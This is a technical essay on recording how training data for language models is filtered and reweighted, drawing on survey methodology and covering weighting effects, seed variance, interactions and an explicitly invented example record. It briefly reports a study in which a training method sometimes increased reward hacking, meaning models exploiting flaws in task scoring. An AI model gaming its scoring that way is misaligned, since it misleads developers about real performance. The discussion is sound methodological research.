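The wording and order of survey questions change people's answers, and the design of a labeling task similarly changes the labels that train a filter's classifier. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label the same 3,000 tweets using five versions of the task. Hate speech made up 26.8% of annotations when people marked hate speech and offensive language on one screen, but 33.5% when they marked hate speech in the whole batch before marking offensive language. Models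 trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions. A record of a filter should therefore include the instructions and layout that its annotators saw.

### Where the comparison fails

A pollster usually wants to describe a definite population, such as a country's adults, and a census gives its size and composition. No census exists of the text a model ought to learn from. Restoring the natural shares of web text reproduces whatever imbalance the web already had. The developer therefore has to choose a target, and a record should explain why they chose it.

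Even with a clear target, weights cannot replace missing data. Sarig and colleagues point out that a survey of people in the United States cannot represent Canadians, however much other information the researchers have. Likewise, if a filter removes every page on a subject, weighting the remaining pages cannot restore that subject.

The order of training text can also greatly affect a model, whereas a survey's weighted average is the same whatever the order of the interviews. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general-knowledge text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. The model scored 36.6% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, when the mathematics came last, 27.7% when the two were mixed throughout, and 0.8% when the mathematics came first. The amounts and weights were the same each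 time, so a record of only those would be identical for all three models.

Finally, the effects of a correction can spread in training but not in a poll. If a pollster gives young people more weight, the result changes only through their answers. But training a model on one subject can change its behavior on another, which is probably how the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

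### Do weights keep their effect in large networks?

Some research suggests that the weights given to training examples can stop mattering. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) note that a simple model usually cannot fit all its data. A straight line through curved data has to miss some points, and the weights determine which. A large neural network may be able to fit every point, in which case there is no trade-off for the weights to affect.

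Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photos of cats from 5,000 photos of dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favor of either animal. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights had no clear effect, but removing some photos of one animal did have a lasting effect.

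Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect fades. Let m be the *margin*, which measures how far an example is on the correct side of the boundary between classes. For a large margin, the standard loss is roughly e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters when margins are around 5 but is hardly noticeable when they are in the hundreds. Training keeps increasing the margins even after the model classifies every example correctly.

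The fading can be very slow. For linear models, Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining distance from the unweighted solution. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If the model cannot classify every example correctly, the weights affect even the final solution.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) attributes the problem to the exponential shape of the standard loss rather than the size of the network. Loss functions that fall more slowly restored the effect of the weights. Language models normally train with the standard loss, so applying this remedy would mean changing their loss function.

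Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show how loss weights help early in training. They trained a network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. The network could tell all four apart by about step 70 with weights and about step 183 without them. In the simplified mathematical model they use to explain this, weighted and unweighted training end with the same result.

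The effect is less likely to disappear in the pretraining of language models. Developers usually train on most of the text only a few times, and even a perfect model could not predict every next word, because the same sentence can continue in many ways. The loss therefore stays well above zero, and the model still has to trade some documents off against others. Li and colleagues' results support this. When they kept the mixture of knowledge and mathematics fixed but doubled the loss on mathematics after an initial warm-up, the GSM8K score rose from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%. These are single runs, so the change in MMLU could be chance, but the gain in mathematics is large.

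Fine-tuning may be different, since developers often repeat a small set of examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the greatest estimated influence on this behavior, then doubled their weight or set it to zero. The effects were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction, and larger weights did not consistently produce larger effects. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behavior much more, and in the intended direction. Perfect fitting of the examples may not explain the weak effects of reweighting, because deleting the examples also had little effect. A developer cannot assume that changing the weight of examples changed a model's behavior.

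A record should also state how the developer applied a weight, for example by sampling a source twice as often or by doubling its loss. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that these two methods are equivalent if every training step uses all the data, but not if each step uses a small random batch, as in practice. With random batches, the average update is the same, but the updates vary by different amounts from step to step.

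### The effective size of a reweighted training run

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of text, of which 10 billion come from medical reference works. The developer raises the share of these works from 10% to 20% and still trains on 100 billion tokens. The weight of the medical source is 0.20/0.10 = 2, and the weight of everything else is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. Kish's formula gives, in billions of tokens,

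n_eff = (10 × 2 + 90 × 0.89)² / (10 × 2² + 90 × 0.89²) ≈ 100² / 111 ≈ 90

In a poll, the same weights would increase the margin of error by about 5% if they were unrelated to the answers. The figure has no such meaning in training, because it would be 90 billion whether the source contained medical reference works or insults, which would affect the model very differently.

The effective size also depends on the unit. Suppose the medical documents average 10,000 tokens and the others 1,000. The effective size is then about 98% of the actual size when counted in documents, instead of 90%. Pollsters do not have this problem because each respondent is one natural unit, while neighboring tokens in a document are far from independent.

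The figure also doesn't measure how much less the model learns from repeated text. If the developer doubles the source by sampling it twice, the model trains on 20 billion medical tokens. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, these are worth about 19.7 billion fresh ones, so the loss is very small. The developer also has to leave out 10 billion tokens of other text, and the effect depends on what that text contains.

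*svylearn* (Adetunji and Adetunji, 2026) draws a similar distinction in software for training models on survey data. It uses Kish's figure to measure how concentrated the weights are, and describes a related effective sample size as "a variance equivalence, not a theorem about model complexity or power". Kish's figure is still worth publishing because it summarizes in one number how unequal the weights are, but it belongs in the description of the weights rather than among the side effects.

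### Repeated runs as the counterpart of sampling error

A poll's margin of error measures how much its result would vary if the pollster drew another random sample. The closest equivalent for a model is how much its behavior varies when the developer repeats the training with a different random seed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* includes a formula for the number of runs a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% level, when repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, a developer needs about

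n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each version. In the paper's experiments, σ was about 4.4 percentage points. Detecting the largest measured effect, 6.3 points, would have taken 11 runs of each version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken 40. The team could afford neither.

A standard deviation can also hide an outlier. The three runs behind the 4.4 points scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found mostly consistent training, with a few outliers. Listing the score of every run is therefore better than giving only an average and a standard deviation.

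In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one training method reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6. In about a fifth of runs, reward hacking increased. The runs covered five models, so the random seed doesn't account for all of this variation. Still, a developer who trained once and saw a large improvement could easily have overstated the method's benefit.

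Developers who try many versions also need to report how many they tried. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten random selections from the same data. The average score was 31.9 and the best was 32.5, so reporting only the best would have shown a gain of 0.6 points from luck alone. They therefore compared their AI agents' selections with the best random run as well as the average.

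### Recording interactions with four runs

Suppose a model shows some unwanted behavior in 20% of tests. The developer tries two corrections, filtering the data and adding new text, and trains a model for each combination of them.

| | No added text | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 9% |
| Filter | 14% | 8% |

The filter alone lowers the rate by 6 points, and the added text alone lowers it by 11. If the effects simply added up, both together would lower it by 17 points, to 3%. The actual rate is 8%, so the *interaction* is 5 points. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, gives the general formula:

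interaction = M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

Here M₁₁ is the result with both corrections, M₁₀ and M₀₁ are the results with one each, and M₀₀ is the result with neither. In the example, 8 − 14 − 9 + 20 = 5. The corrections overlap, perhaps because they prevent many of the same failures.

The answer depends on the scale of measurement. The filter alone multiplies the rate by 0.7, and the added text alone multiplies it by 0.45. If the two effects multiplied, the rate would be 6.3%, much closer to the actual 8%. The choice of scale can even reverse the conclusion. In Tice and colleagues' experiment on text about AI, adding good examples made the filter's effect before post-training smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion. Readers who have all four rates can do either calculation.

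Corrections at different stages of training can interact too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The more forum text they added, the more toxic the models were. But when they adjusted the models' internal activations to suppress toxicity, models trained on a moderate amount of forum text became less toxic than the model trained on none. A developer who tested a toxicity filter only before such an adjustment could therefore record that it reduced toxicity, even though it made the finished model more toxic.

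An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because its estimate combines the chance variation of four results. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, the estimate has a standard deviation of 2σ with one run of each version, compared with 1.4σ for the difference between two runs. The number of combinations also doubles with each correction, so testing every combination of five corrections would require 32 versions.

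One way to reduce the number of training runs is to train one model on the full recipe and one more for each correction, with only that correction left out. Five corrections then take six models. *CONCORD-Rec* includes such removals alongside all eight combinations of its three main components. In the example, removing the filter from the full recipe would raise the rate from 8% to 9%. That is enough to decide whether to keep the filter, but it would not show that the filter lowers the rate by 6 points when used alone.

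### A hypothetical record

The record below, including its numbers, is invented. It covers a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The model often answers as if false health claims were true, for example by explaining how to use a worthless remedy. The developer filters out pages that promote such remedies and doubles the share of medical reference works. The results use the four rates from the previous example.

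| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the model accept fewer false health claims. Target: at most 10% on 2,000 test questions |
| Rule | During all of pretraining, delete web pages that a classifier scores above a fixed threshold for promoting false remedies, and sample medical reference works twice. The annotators' instructions are in an appendix |
| Amount | The filter removes 1.9% of documents and 3% of tokens (3 billion). Of 200 removed pages chosen at random, 38 are harmless, including pages that debunk the remedies |
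| Weights | Medical works 2, other remaining text 0.92, removed text 0. No change to the loss. Kish effective size: 88 billion tokens |
| Comparison runs | Three seeds for each of five versions: neither correction, filter only, doubled source only, both, and random removal of 3 billion tokens |
| Prediction, dated before training | 70% chance of meeting the target; 20% chance that the model rejects true health claims at least 2 points more often; 10% chance that general knowledge falls by at least 1 point |
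| Intended effect | False claims accepted: 20% with neither, 14% with the filter, 9% with the doubled source, 8% with both, 19% with random removal. Standard deviation between runs: 1.5 points. Effect of both: −12 ± 2.7 points |
| Side effects tested | True health claims rejected: 4% to 9% (+5 ± 2). Correct answers on the history of medicine: 61% to 55% (−6 ± 4). General knowledge: 45.2% to 44.9% (−0.3 ± 0.8). False claims accepted in Spanish: 31% to 29% (−2 ± 5) |
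| Side effects not tested | Other languages, questions about animals' health, differences between dialects, behavior with web search |
| Withheld | The classifier and its threshold, because sellers of false remedies could adjust their pages to pass. The names of two publishers, because of contracts. Auditors can inspect both |
| Revisions | Four months after release, users report health warnings in ordinary recipes. New tests find them in 0.5% of recipes with neither correction, 0.6% with the filter, 6% with the doubled source and 6% with both. The next version lowers the source's share to 15% |

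The margins are 95% intervals for the variation between training runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/3), or about 1.2. Multiplying this by 2.2, rather than the usual 1.96, because the standard deviation comes from only 15 runs, gives a margin of 2.7 points. The margins do not cover how the results would change with a different set of test questions.

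The interaction is 5 ± 3.9 points, so the two corrections probably overlap, but the size of the overlap is unclear. With the source already doubled, the filter lowers the rate by only 1 ± 2.7 points. Confirming a 1-point effect with 90% reliability would take about 48 runs of each version. Since the filter also deletes harmless pages, the developer might reasonably drop it instead.

The random removal checks whether the filter works merely because the model trains on less varied web text. It changes the rate by only 1 point, so the filter's 6-point effect depends on which pages it removes. The record has no similar check for the doubled source. Doubling a different source of the same size would show whether the medical content was responsible.

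The developer correctly expected success, but the model also started rejecting true claims, which the developer had thought unlikely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a real example of recording expectations in advance. Its team set thresholds before a stage of reinforcement learning, then reported that one improvement, of 9.1 points, fell short of its threshold.

Listing every test also protects readers from false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and the correction affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one result will be outside its 95% margin. Readers could not allow for this if the developer published only the most striking result.

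The warnings in recipes, like OpenAI's goblins, were discovered without a planned test. The developer can trace them to the doubled source because it saved all the comparison models. Testing saved models takes far less compute than training new ones, so a developer that has trained comparison models should keep them.

### What comparison runs cost

The main objection to such a record is its expense. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same cost per run, training four versions with three seeds each would take about 240,000 hours and $420,000. For the largest commercial models, even one extra run would be a major expense.

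Much of the record needs no extra training, however. The purpose, rule, amount and weights come from work the developer has to do anyway, and software can save them automatically. For each attempt, the system built by Kang and colleagues saves the selection script, a list of the chosen data, the test scores and notes on the reasoning. Developers may also already have unpublished comparisons. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) discloses more than 200 controlled experiments, including ones that did not work.

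Small proxy models are the obvious way to save money on new comparisons. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a proxy with a tenth of each needs about a hundredth of the compute. All 15 runs in the hypothetical record would add about 15% to the compute for the full model.

But small models can give the wrong answer. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing data. In one test with a 125-million-parameter model, slightly raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, reversed which of two datasets was better. Developers usually tune this setting for the full model, so testing a small model at one fixed rate may lead them to choose a dataset that performs worse after tuning. Wang and colleagues found that training the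 small model at very low learning rates largely solved the problem. Its dataset rankings then had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a tuned model of 1 billion parameters.

These rankings concern how well models predict text, and even the larger models had only 1 billion parameters. The results are much weaker evidence about behavior such as deception, which a small model may not be capable of. Proxies are therefore more useful for finding likely side effects than for ruling them out.

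A developer can also repeat only part of the training. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to change selected batches of data and retrain from a saved checkpoint instead of from the beginning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing sources for midtraining in smaller models, using half new data and half data from an earlier stage, partly to find unwanted interactions early. Such tests work well for corrections made late in training. They are less reliable for a filter applied from the start, because Tice and colleagues found that the same kind of document could have opposite effects on the finished model depending on when it entered training.

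The number of repeat runs needed can depend on the measure. In the bracket experiments of *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the average gain across tests was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds, although the result on the grammar test changed sign. Three runs may be enough to measure a broad average, but a narrow side effect can need many more. A developer with a limited budget could test many behaviors in proxy models, then train one full-size comparison model to check the effects that seem most serious. The record should then give the model size and number of runs used to measure each effect.
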